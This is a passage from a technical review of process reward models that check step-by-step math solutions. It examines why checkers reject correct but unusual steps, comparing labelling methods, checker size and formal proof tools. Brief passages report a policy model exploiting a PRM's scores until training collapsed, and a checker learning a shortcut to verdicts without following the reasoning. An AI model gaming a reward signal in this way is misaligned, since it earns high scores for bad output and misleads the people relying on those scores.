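|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: judge's labels instead of rollouts | 59% → 3% | 13% → 25% |
| Zhang and colleagues: rollout labels filtered by a judge | 72% → 15% | 13% → 56% |
| Xie and colleagues: cleaned rollout labels | 39.9% → 39.5% | 13% → 36% |

Zhang and colleagues' PRMs improved on both measures, so they did not simply become more lenient. The judge had 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the PRMs, and the PRMs presumably gained some of its greater ability by training on its labels. But the PRMs were no larger after the change, so a fixed limit of 7-billion-parameter models can't explain why they had rejected most correct olympiad-level solutions.

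This points to data bias, though not specifically against unusual steps. A PRM can also accept a step without understanding it, because it may have learned that competent-looking work is usually correct. That would help it accept most correct solutions but would do little for unusual ones.

Xie and colleagues' data cleaning more than doubled F1 on OlympiadBench but left false rejections almost unchanged. Averaged over the four parts of *ProcessBench*, false rejections fell from 29% to 26%, while the share of errors found rose from 20% to 47%. One likely reason false rejections fell so little is that only the PRM's own revisions can raise the label of a correct step.

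The judge's labels may have helped so much more because the judge examines the step itself, so it can accept a correct step from which every continuation failed. Xie and colleagues used a language model only to check whether a successful continuation had corrected an earlier step. Better labels may require a way to assess the steps the completer couldn't finish from, not just cleaner evidence from its continuations.

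Zhang and colleagues also trained a 72-billion-parameter PRM with their filtering method, which allows the opposite comparison: similar data and a much larger checker.

| Part of *ProcessBench* | 7B: correct solutions rejected | 72B: correct solutions rejected | 7B: errors found | 72B: errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.6% | 2.1% | 72.0% | 78.7% |
| MATH | 9.6% | 11.8% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
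| OlympiadBench | 14.5% | 18.0% | 55.7% | 67.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 17.0% | 21.2% | 55.2% | 64.8% |

The larger PRM found more errors in every part but rejected slightly more correct solutions in the three harder ones, so size alone did not remove the remaining false rejections. If the smaller model had rejected correct solutions mainly because it was too small to follow them, the larger one should have rejected fewer. However, the larger model may just be stricter, and a different cut-off might reverse the result.

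Best-of-N tests can also fail to show large changes in false rejection. When Zhang and colleagues replaced rollout labels with the judge's, average accuracy from choosing among eight solutions went from 65.9% to 65.3%, even though the PRM now accepted nearly all correct olympiad-level solutions. One reason is that best-of-N counts a right answer as a success even when the reasoning is flawed, while a better PRM should give such a solution a lower score. A best-of-N gain therefore can't substitute for the fixed-checker test.

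### Training without step labels or known answers

Human labellers can reject steps that take too long to check, and completers can fail to finish a solution from a correct step. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky and colleagues avoid both problems by using neither human step labels nor known answers. They start from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, and use the probabilities it assigns to a plus or minus sign after each step.

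For a possible first error at step j, the score is

S(j) = log p⁻(j) + the sum of log p⁺(t) over all earlier steps t,

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the model's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect". If the solution has no error, the score is the sum of log p⁺ over all its steps. The most plausible verdict is the one with the highest score.

Suppose the model gives three steps of the complement argument probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 of being correct. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. "No error" gets 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.49, and "first error at step 2" gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the model accepts the solution.

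If eight more steps at 0.9 followed the pairing step instead of one, the probability of "no error" would fall to 0.23 and the model would reject the solution. The pairing step would then need a probability of about 0.70 for the model to accept it. A long solution with one doubtful but correct step is therefore at particular risk of rejection, because every later step lowers the probability of "no error".

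The team's main addition is to score about 13 solutions together, so that the model judges each one after seeing the others and their proposed verdicts. They then train a PRM to choose verdicts with high joint scores. On its own, this method favours giving every solution the same verdict, such as "correct", so they penalise batches in which too many verdicts are the same. The PRM uses the same base model as the scoring, and after training it judges solutions one at a time.

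Gadetsky and colleagues report accuracy on correct solutions separately. Their comparison is with the same base model scoring each solution on its own.

| Part of *ProcessBench* | Correct solutions rejected, before and after training | Errors found, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25% → 11% | 37% → 44% |
| MATH | 39% → 28% | 33% → 41% |
| OlympiadBench | 54% → 45% | 22% → 35% |
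| Omni-MATH | 56% → 52% | 19% → 34% |

Both measures improved without any outside labels, so the base model could recognise more correct solutions than its separate judgements suggested. But false rejections fell least on the hardest problems, where the trained PRM still rejected about half of the correct solutions. The team also trained a supervised version on human labels, which would have been a better test of whether those labels cause false rejections, but their full *ProcessBench* results don't include it.

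The supervised and unsupervised PRMs performed almost identically at choosing among eight solutions, averaging 60.0% with labels and 60.1% without them. In reinforcement learning, the unsupervised PRM was harder to exploit. Training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the supervised PRM's scores collapsed within 50 iterations, while training on the unsupervised PRM's scores ran to the end. This result concerns high scores for bad output more than low scores for good steps.

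Removing human labels doesn't remove every preference for familiar arguments. The training signal is still the language model's estimate of which verdict is plausible. If the language model rates complement arguments as implausible because it has seen few of them, the PRM will learn to do the same.

### Labels from formal tools

Formal tools can label an unconventional step correctly even when it looks implausible or they can't finish the solution from it. In 2025, Kamoi and colleagues introduced FOVER, which trains PRMs on steps checked by two such tools. Z3 tests whether logical constraints can hold together, and Isabelle checks proofs written in a formal language. The hope is that this training will also make PRMs better at judging ordinary written mathematics.

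*VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) reports that FOVER transfers to ordinary mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. The paper gives FOVER's average step accuracy on *ProcessBench* as 77.9%, compared with 74.4% for a PRM trained on PRM800K and 70.8% for one trained with the *Math-Shepherd* method. It does not report accuracy on correct solutions separately, so the gain could come entirely from finding more errors.

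VeriBound is an attempt to explain when this transfer should work. Leaving out terms that shrink as the training set grows, its main result is

error on new tasks ≤ training error + Δ + D × (1 + 2L).

Δ is the chance that a formal tool gives a wrong label. D measures how much the new steps differ from the training steps, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. L limits how sharply the PRM's score can change between similar steps. More training examples reduce the omitted terms but not Δ or D, so a million perfectly labelled logic steps might be of little use for checking olympiad solutions if the two kinds of step differ too much.

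That much is sensible, but the formula can't explain transfer from formal proofs to ordinary prose. D is a total variation distance, which is close to 1 whenever a simple rule can tell the two kinds of step apart, as it can with a line of Isabelle and a sentence about subsets. If the PRM sees the steps in those forms, the limit on its error exceeds 1, which tells us nothing because an error rate can never exceed 1. If FOVER works, the PRM must learn something that both kinds of reasoning share, which D does not measure.

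The theory also assumes that similar steps get similar labels, but in mathematics a tiny change can make a step wrong. For example, the correct line 10 × 2⁹ and the mistaken 10 × 2¹⁰ differ only in the exponent.

Rahman and Alsharari report that accuracy on new tasks fell from 78.6% to 70.5% as D rose from 0.05 to 0.30. A drop is plausible, but their numbers are inconsistent. At D = 0.30, they give the limit on error as 0.252, although their formula adds D to terms that can't be negative, so the limit should be at least 0.30. A weight on D, which they mention in their experiments but leave out of the theorem, may explain the difference. They also give the measured error at D = 0.30 as 0.103, though an accuracy of 70.5% would normally mean an error of 0.295. I would treat VeriBound as an argument for keeping training tasks close to the tasks of interest, not as a reliable estimate of the benefit.

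Even if a limit on a PRM's average error is correct, the PRM can still fail on rare steps. If correct but unusual steps make up 2% of a test, rejecting all of them adds only 0.02 to the PRM's overall error. Formal training data would help with the complement argument only if it included such arguments, or at least enough varied methods for the PRM to learn to judge a step by its logic.

### Scores with a reliability estimate

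Developers could also accept that some scores will be wrong and have the PRM indicate which ones to trust. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li and colleagues trained a model called BetaPRM to do this for problems with images. For each step, it estimates the chance that the solution will reach the right answer, μ, and a concentration, κ, which is higher when the PRM is more confident. The uncertainty of the estimate is

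σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

The invented score of 0.31 for the pairing step has an uncertainty of about 0.21 when κ = 4, so it is little more than a guess. When κ = 99, the uncertainty is about 0.05.

The training data record how many of 16 continuations from each step reached the right answer. An ordinary PRM learns to predict the exact share that succeeded. BetaPRM instead learns to predict a range of plausible success rates that makes the observed count likely, with an extra penalty for confident estimates that are far from the observed share.

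Li and colleagues compared BetaPRM with conventional PRMs trained from the same four base models. When used to choose among 16 solutions, BetaPRM raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points. Its overall F1 for detecting wrong steps was about the same, between 0.6 points lower and 1.2 points higher. They do not report accuracy on correct steps separately, so their results don't show whether BetaPRM rejects fewer of them.

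The selection rule's use of uncertainty could even count against unusual solutions. The rule averages the step scores, then subtracts a penalty for the share of steps whose uncertainty is above a limit. The complement argument averages 0.71. If the uncertainty of the PRM's mistakenly low score for the pairing step is below the limit, the total stays at 0.71. If it is above the limit, the total falls, and the correct solution is less likely to be selected.

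Li and colleagues also use uncertainty to decide where to use more computation. Their system stops early when one solution is reliably ahead. Otherwise, it picks another promising solution, goes back to just before a low-scoring or uncertain step, and generates new continuations from there. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and accuracy rose slightly on all four benchmarks. The method gives the policy model another chance to solve the problem but doesn't recheck the doubtful step. Sending such steps to a stronger checker might be more useful for unusual methods.

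Rechecking only uncertain scores would work only if the PRM were uncertain about the steps it wrongly rejects. BetaPRM's confidence applies to its estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer, not to whether the step is correct. If the completer succeeds from the pairing step only 5% of the time, 16 continuations will produce at most one success in 81% of cases. After training on many such counts, the PRM could become confident that the chance of success is about 5%. That estimate would be accurate for the completer, but a developer who rechecked only uncertain scores would miss the step.

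## When the checker cannot follow the reasoning

Changing the data while keeping the model fixed shows whether the data caused a PRM's false rejections. The opposite test keeps the data fixed and uses a more capable checker, either a larger model or one allowed to reason for longer. If the more capable checker rejects fewer correct steps and finds at least as many errors, the original checker's limited ability was part of the problem. If it rejects just as many correct steps, the labels or the cut-off are more likely causes.

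This test is hard to run because changing the checker also tends to change its training data. A larger model has usually trained on different text, and a checker that reasons in writing has to learn from new examples of written reasoning.

### Letting the checker write out its reasoning

An ordinary PRM scores a step immediately after reading it, whereas a generative PRM writes an analysis first. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a generative PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For each step, the model reviews the earlier steps, states the new step's purpose, traces where its numbers come from, checks for conflicts with earlier lines and redoes the calculation. It then answers yes or no to whether the step is correct.

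For the step that pairs each subset with its complement, such an analysis might include the fact that a subset with k elements has a complement with 10 − k elements, so the two sizes add up to 10. Each of those lines is easy, even for a model that has seen few complement arguments.

To make training data, the team had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write four analyses for each example from PRM800K and kept those whose verdict matched the human label. They then had the new PRM write several analyses of the same step and trained it to prefer the ones that matched the label. In testing, the PRM writes ten analyses of each step and scores the step by the average probability of "yes".

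Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K is a good comparison because it started from the same model and was trained on the same human labels, but it scores each step directly. The table gives results on *ProcessBench*.

| Part of *ProcessBench* | Direct score: correct solutions rejected | Written analysis: correct solutions rejected | Direct score: errors found | Written analysis: errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
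| GSM8K | 4.7% | 8.3% | 53.1% | 72.0% |
| MATH | 9.9% | 16.5% | 48.0% | 71.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 12.7% | 32.2% | 35.7% | 60.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 13.9% | 34.4% | 29.8% | 55.5% |

The PRM with written analyses found many more errors, but it also rejected more correct solutions in every part, with the largest increase on the hardest problems. Before the preference training, it rejected 22.7% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, so both stages of training made it stricter.

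Some of this gap comes from the cut-off. Both PRMs reject a step that scores below 0.5, but She and colleagues found that the direct scorer reaches its best F1 at a higher cut-off. Raising its cut-off would make it reject more correct solutions too.

Incorrect labels may be another cause. Like ThinkPRM's filter, this one discards an analysis that rightly accepts a step the labeller marked as bad. Preference training then favours an analysis with an invented fault over the correct one. The PRM would learn to generate arguments for the labeller's verdict, and a more able PRM might generate more convincing ones. The study doesn't measure how often this happens.

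A comparison of two OpenAI models suggests instead that the checker's ability is the limit. On OlympiadBench, GPT-4o rejected 42% of the correct solutions and found 46% of the errors, while the reasoning model o1-mini rejected 4% and found 80%. The two models differ in more than reasoning time, but a more able checker would be expected to do better on both measures, as o1-mini did. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rejected only 6% of the correct solutions, but it found just 31% of the errors, so its low rejection rate is probably due largely to leniency.

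### Checking the same step many times

A checker can also use more computation by judging the same step several times and taking a majority vote. As with AURORA's repeated judgements, this helps only if the checker is right more often than not. If 15 independent checks each have a 70% chance of accepting a correct step, a majority accepts it 95% of the time, but this falls to 5% if each check has only a 30% chance.

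*ScalePRM* used voting to make training labels without relying on known answers. Qwen3-32B checked each solution 16 times, and the team took a majority vote on every step. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM on the checks that matched the vote. Its F1 on *ProcessBench* was 67.5, compared with 63.9 for a PRM trained on single checks by the same model. On 788 steps that the team labelled by hand, the majority vote agreed with their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for single checks.

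Voting also helped when a 14-billion-parameter model did the checking, raising F1 from 61.8 to 65.1, which is better than a single check by the 32-billion-parameter model. Many of the smaller model's mistakes must have been occasional ones that it could avoid on another attempt.

Giving the checker the known answer helped less than voting and produced an F1 of 66.4. The team explains that the answer distracts the checker from the steps. If a solution ends in the wrong number, the checker tends to mark its sound steps as wrong too. For example, it might reject the pairing step in a complement argument because of a slip in the last line.

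A version of the PRM that explained each verdict in writing scored 65.7 on error detection, slightly below the version that gave only verdicts. But it worked better as a reward for reinforcement learning. A policy model trained on its verdicts averaged 47.4% on six sets of problems, compared with 44.1% for a policy model trained with the verdict-only PRM. *ScalePRM* doesn't give separate accuracies on correct solutions, so we can't tell whether voting or written explanations reduced false rejections.

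### Learning to check steps from whole-solution verdicts

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, train a model without giving it step labels. In their method, TIPS, a language model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels every step as right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is right. It receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The model's step labels don't affect the reward, but training reinforces the entire response, including those labels and the reasoning behind them.

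Here is how this could work on the complement solution, which correctly ends in 5120. The model writes four checks:

- Two accept every step and predict a right answer, so each earns 1.
- One rejects the pairing step and predicts a wrong answer, so it earns 0.
- One rejects the pairing step but still predicts a right answer, perhaps because it has worked out 5120 itself. It also earns 1.

The average reward is 0.75. Training makes the three successful checks more likely and the unsuccessful one less likely, so it discourages a false rejection that leads to the wrong overall verdict but reinforces one that doesn't.

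Fan and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect better step checking. Let Z be the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D whether the answer is right, and R what the model has worked out before it starts to write. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is how much information the reasoning contains about the step labels. On the right, the first term is the model's initial uncertainty about the answer, the second grows with its error rate P (up to 50%), and the third is the uncertainty that remains even when the correct steps are known. If these terms are 1, 0.47 (for an error rate of 10%) and 0.2 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the step labels.

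The result doesn't guarantee that the model uses this information to label steps correctly. It is also weaker on hard problems, where *ProcessBench* found that many solutions with right answers contain wrong steps.

With only 3,200 training solutions, the method raised the F1 score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model designed for long reasoning from 60.3 to 85.2 on *ProcessBench*. That is higher than any other trained PRM in the comparison, including a 72-billion-parameter model that scored 78.3, but lower than o1-mini's 87.9.

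The team doesn't report what share of correct solutions the model rejects, but its F1 score puts an upper limit on that share. On OlympiadBench, the trained model scored 83.5. Even if it found every error, it would have to accept 0.835 / (2 − 0.835), or 72%, of the correct solutions to reach that score, so it rejects at most 28%. If it finds about 80% of the errors, as o1-mini does, it rejects about 13%. Before training, its score of 59.5 could have come with any false rejection rate from 0 to 58%, so we don't know whether, or by how much, TIPS lowered the rate.

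Fan and colleagues tested whether the model had become a better checker because it had become better at mathematics. They compared checking performance with accuracy on problems from two 2026 competitions, AIME and HMMT. They also trained one model to solve problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers.

| Model | AIME | HMMT | *ProcessBench* F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.3% | 36.4% | 63.8 |
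| The same, trained to solve problems | 55.8% | 33.3% | 62.8 |
| The same, trained with TIPS | 53.3% | 31.8% | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.0% | 53.0% | 60.3 |
| The same, trained with TIPS | 80.8% | 54.6% | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 86.7% | 74.2% | 80.3 |

Training with TIPS greatly improved checking and hardly changed problem-solving. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model was a much worse checker than the 30-billion-parameter one, and its size could easily have seemed to be the reason. After a short period of training on final answers, it was the better checker. How well a model checks solutions without such training can therefore be a poor guide to the reasoning it can follow.

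The non-reasoning 4-billion-parameter model needed written reasoning to benefit much from training. Training raised its F1 by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 points, from 47.5, when it gave labels alone.

Even with this method, a checker can reach the right verdict without following the argument. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting whether the answer was right, but its step checking peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had learned a shortcut to the overall verdict. Two annotators with PhD-level training reviewed 60 checks by a TIPS model and found that it had located the first error correctly in 47, but that its explanation was accurate in only 38 of those.

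### Larger checkers and other models' solutions

In *ProcessBench*, a 72-billion-parameter PRM rejected correct solutions slightly more often than a 7-billion-parameter one trained in the same way. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found the opposite with general-purpose models. They had models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters check whole solutions to nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge. Within each model family, larger models consistently rejected fewer correct solutions.

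The difference may arise because a trained PRM learns to reproduce its labels, including the bad ones, while a prompted model has no step labels to copy. In Lu and colleagues' study, greater ability may therefore reduce false rejections more directly. But they counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so some of the rejected solutions may have (in fact) contained faulty reasoning that justified the rejection.

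By contrast, models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions that they or related models had written, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from unrelated models. Lu and colleagues also used text embeddings to measure how similar two models' solutions were. The more a solver's work resembled the checker's own, the more often the checker accepted the solver's wrong solutions.

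This result shows that familiarity affects judgement by making checkers more lenient towards familiar mistakes. It doesn't establish that they reject correct solutions for being unfamiliar. Embeddings capture wording and topic as well as method.

The team recommends choosing a checker from a different family, based on a measure they call verifier gain. This is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy without a checker. It assumes that the solver can keep trying until the checker accepts something, so it gives little weight to false rejections. With a solver that is right half the time, a checker that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones has a gain of 25 points. One that accepts only 50% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones has a gain of 41 points. The measure doesn't show whether the correct solutions that the second checker rejects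 are the ones with unusual methods.

Checking can require less ability than solving. Lu and colleagues point to Sudoku, where finding a solution may take a long search but checking a completed grid is quick. Multiplying two matrices offers no such shortcut, and checking a fact usually requires knowing it. The complement argument is more like Sudoku. Thinking of pairing the subsets may be hard, but confirming that the pairing works takes only a line or two.

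PRMs can benefit from the same difference. Liu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter PRM usefully guided a 72-billion-parameter policy model. They also guided a 7-billion-parameter policy model with PRMs of both sizes. On 500 MATH problems, it scored 76.8% in a single attempt, 88.0% with the small PRM and 91.0% with the large one. On the 2024 AIME, it solved 4, 10 and 11 of the 30 problems, respectively. Some of the improvement over a single attempt came from trying many times, but making the PRM ten times larger added only 3 percentage points on MATH and one problem on the AIME.

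A small PRM can therefore be useful even if it can't solve every problem that its policy model can. But it may be useful because it chooses well among ordinary solutions, so its success doesn't show that it can follow unusual ones.

### Valid research proofs that checkers reject

The problem may be more serious in research, where checkers must assess ideas that are rare in any training data. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tests four ways of checking 21 AI-written proofs from FirstProof, a challenge built from research questions. Experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. All four methods used GPT-5.4 or the related Codex 5.4. The table gives averages over three trials.

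| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's step-by-step agent | 8 | 10 |

The ordinary prompts rejected valid proofs because the models reported gaps that did not exist or objected to unstated conventions. The agent tries to prevent this by writing out every deduction in more detail. For each deduction, it lists what comes from the proof, what comes from outside sources, and which routine facts are used. It then marks the step as verified, open or flawed. It must name a specific error to mark a step as flawed, and must recheck that error before rejecting the proof.

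This made the agent better at catching invalid proofs, but no better at accepting valid ones. It accepted 8 of the 11 valid proofs, one fewer than the method that went through the proof one sentence at a time. With a sample this small, that result is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 39% to 94%, and repeating the trials on the same proofs doesn't make the sample larger.

Two of the three proofs, both answering the same question, were rejected for dividing by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The problem's stated condition allows those entries to be zero, but specialists assume they are positive for matrices of this kind. The third proof was rejected for assuming that a group is linear, which experts in that field take for granted but the general definition doesn't guarantee.

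In each case, the agent followed the argument closely enough to notice a missing assumption. When Sun gave it the reference solution and the original conditions for the third proof, it accepted the proof. These rejections are better described as missing background knowledge than as an inability to reason, and the right examples or reference material might correct them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes similar false alarms in economic theory, where an AI checker objected to mismatched conventions and required unnecessary generality.

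Sun's agent also distinguishes between finding an error and failing to verify a step. If the agent can't complete a difficult step, it leaves the step open instead of calling it flawed. A PRM with a single score has no clear way to make this distinction, since a score of 0.31 could mean either. But the agent accepts a proof only when it has verified every step, so it rejects a proof with open steps after five rounds without progress. Sending these proofs to an expert instead would preserve the distinction.

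Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when Sun asked it simply to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that the model had seen discussions of the FirstProof problems, which were public, so he doesn't treat this as a fair result. Even so, the three rejections may reflect one model's limits rather than those of AI checkers in general.

Checkers are also more likely to reject a correct proof when it is long, as they are with ordinary solutions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calculates that a checker accepts a correct 60-step proof 94% of the time if it wrongly flags one step in 1,000, but only 55% of the time if it wrongly flags one in 100.

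### When developers choose a strict checker

Avoiding false acceptances leads to some false rejections. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that stops searching once its checkers accept a proof, so if they accept a wrong one, the system stops without a correct proof. Its panel gives 16 judgements on each proof. Requiring only 14 favourable judgements raised the share of wrong proofs it accepted from about 1% to 17%, and let in one wrong proof for each correct proof it recovered. These percentages imply that the stricter rule had rejected nearly 30 correct proofs with at least 14 favourable judgements. The rule caused those rejections, since most of the judgements on those proofs were right.

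Instructions can also make a checker reject correct reasoning. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small models could detect most errors with a set of prompts designed for that purpose, but some of these prompts led them to reject as many as 37.3% of correct proofs. To fix this, the paper searches for a combination of prompts that lets the models accept more correct proofs while still finding the errors. *Checking the Checkers* cites an extreme case, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct responses while accepting only 2.0% of wrong ones.

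A high false rejection rate is therefore not enough to show that the checker has reached the limit of its ability. One first has to try a more lenient cut-off or different instructions and see how many wrong solutions the checker then accepts.

A checker's demand for more explanation is a borderline case. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), an AI checker rejected two valid proofs because they reused the same kind of argument several times without spelling out the analogy. The checker might have accepted a longer version, so either better instructions or a better ability to fill in missing lines could help.

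### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts any valid derivation, however unfamiliar. Someone writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean's language, and the software checks that each inference follows from Lean's rules.

Translating the argument into Lean is difficult. Sun notes that Lean depends on libraries of formal mathematics that people build and maintain, such as Mathlib, and these don't yet cover many advanced concepts. If a translator can't express an unusual step, Lean can't check it. Treating every untranslated step as wrong would again reject correct steps, this time because the translator couldn't express them.

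A formal proof of the result doesn't necessarily check the steps in the written solution. Lean can confirm that the sum of k·C(10, k) is 5120 by adding up the terms. That proves the answer but doesn't test the claim that pairing subsets with their complements gives an average size of 5. To check the pairing step, the translator has to state it as a separate claim and prove it.

Unstated conventions also remain a problem in formal proofs. If a translator leaves out the assumption that the diagonal entries are positive, Lean will correctly reject a proof that needs it, because the formal theorem is missing a condition. The translator can then add the condition and try again, which makes the rejection more useful than a low score with no explanation. But someone still has to check that the formal theorem matches what the mathematicians meant.

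AI-written proofs already raise this problem in practice. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about points in the plane, with reasoning that Sun describes as complex and purely informal. Anyone judging such a proof in its original form must be able to follow it. By late 2026, AI companies were releasing some of their models' proofs with Lean versions, so readers could trust a result even if the argument seemed unnatural to them.

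### Three different ceilings

A correct step can get a low score because the checker can't follow it, the completer can't finish the solution from it, or the human labeller can't see why it is true. These limits are separate, so making one model stronger doesn't remove all of them.

| Whose limit | What goes wrong with the pairing step | Why the PRM rejects it | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
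| The checker | It can't work out why the two sizes always add up to 10 | It can't judge the step even with good labels | A larger model, longer reasoning or better training in how to check |
| The completer | It can't get from the pairing step to 5120 | It learned from rollout labels of 0 | A stronger completer, or a judge that examines the step itself |
| The human labeller | They can't see why the pairing works, even with plenty of time | It learned from human labels of "bad" | A more expert labeller, smaller steps or a formal proof |

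The completer's limits bias the PRM's training data. A human labeller's limits do too, but that bias is harder to correct if nobody available can supply better labels. In both cases, a more capable PRM may just learn the bad labels more accurately.

TIPS avoids the limits of the completer and the labeller because it needs only a known final answer. That works for the sum, but many research proofs have no final answer to compare. Someone or something must then judge whether the whole proof is valid, and that judgment is again limited by what the judge can follow.

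Researchers could measure the three limits on the same steps. They would collect steps that a PRM rejects but that experts or formal proofs have shown to be correct. For each step, they would count how often the completer reaches the right answer from it, ask a typical labeller to judge it with and without a time limit, and have the PRM's base model check it with long written reasoning. If only the completer fails, the rejection probably comes from rollout labels. If the base model still fails after it has been given any missing conventions, the step is probably too hard for that model to check. If all three succeed, the low score must have another cause, such as too few similar training examples or too strict a cut-off.
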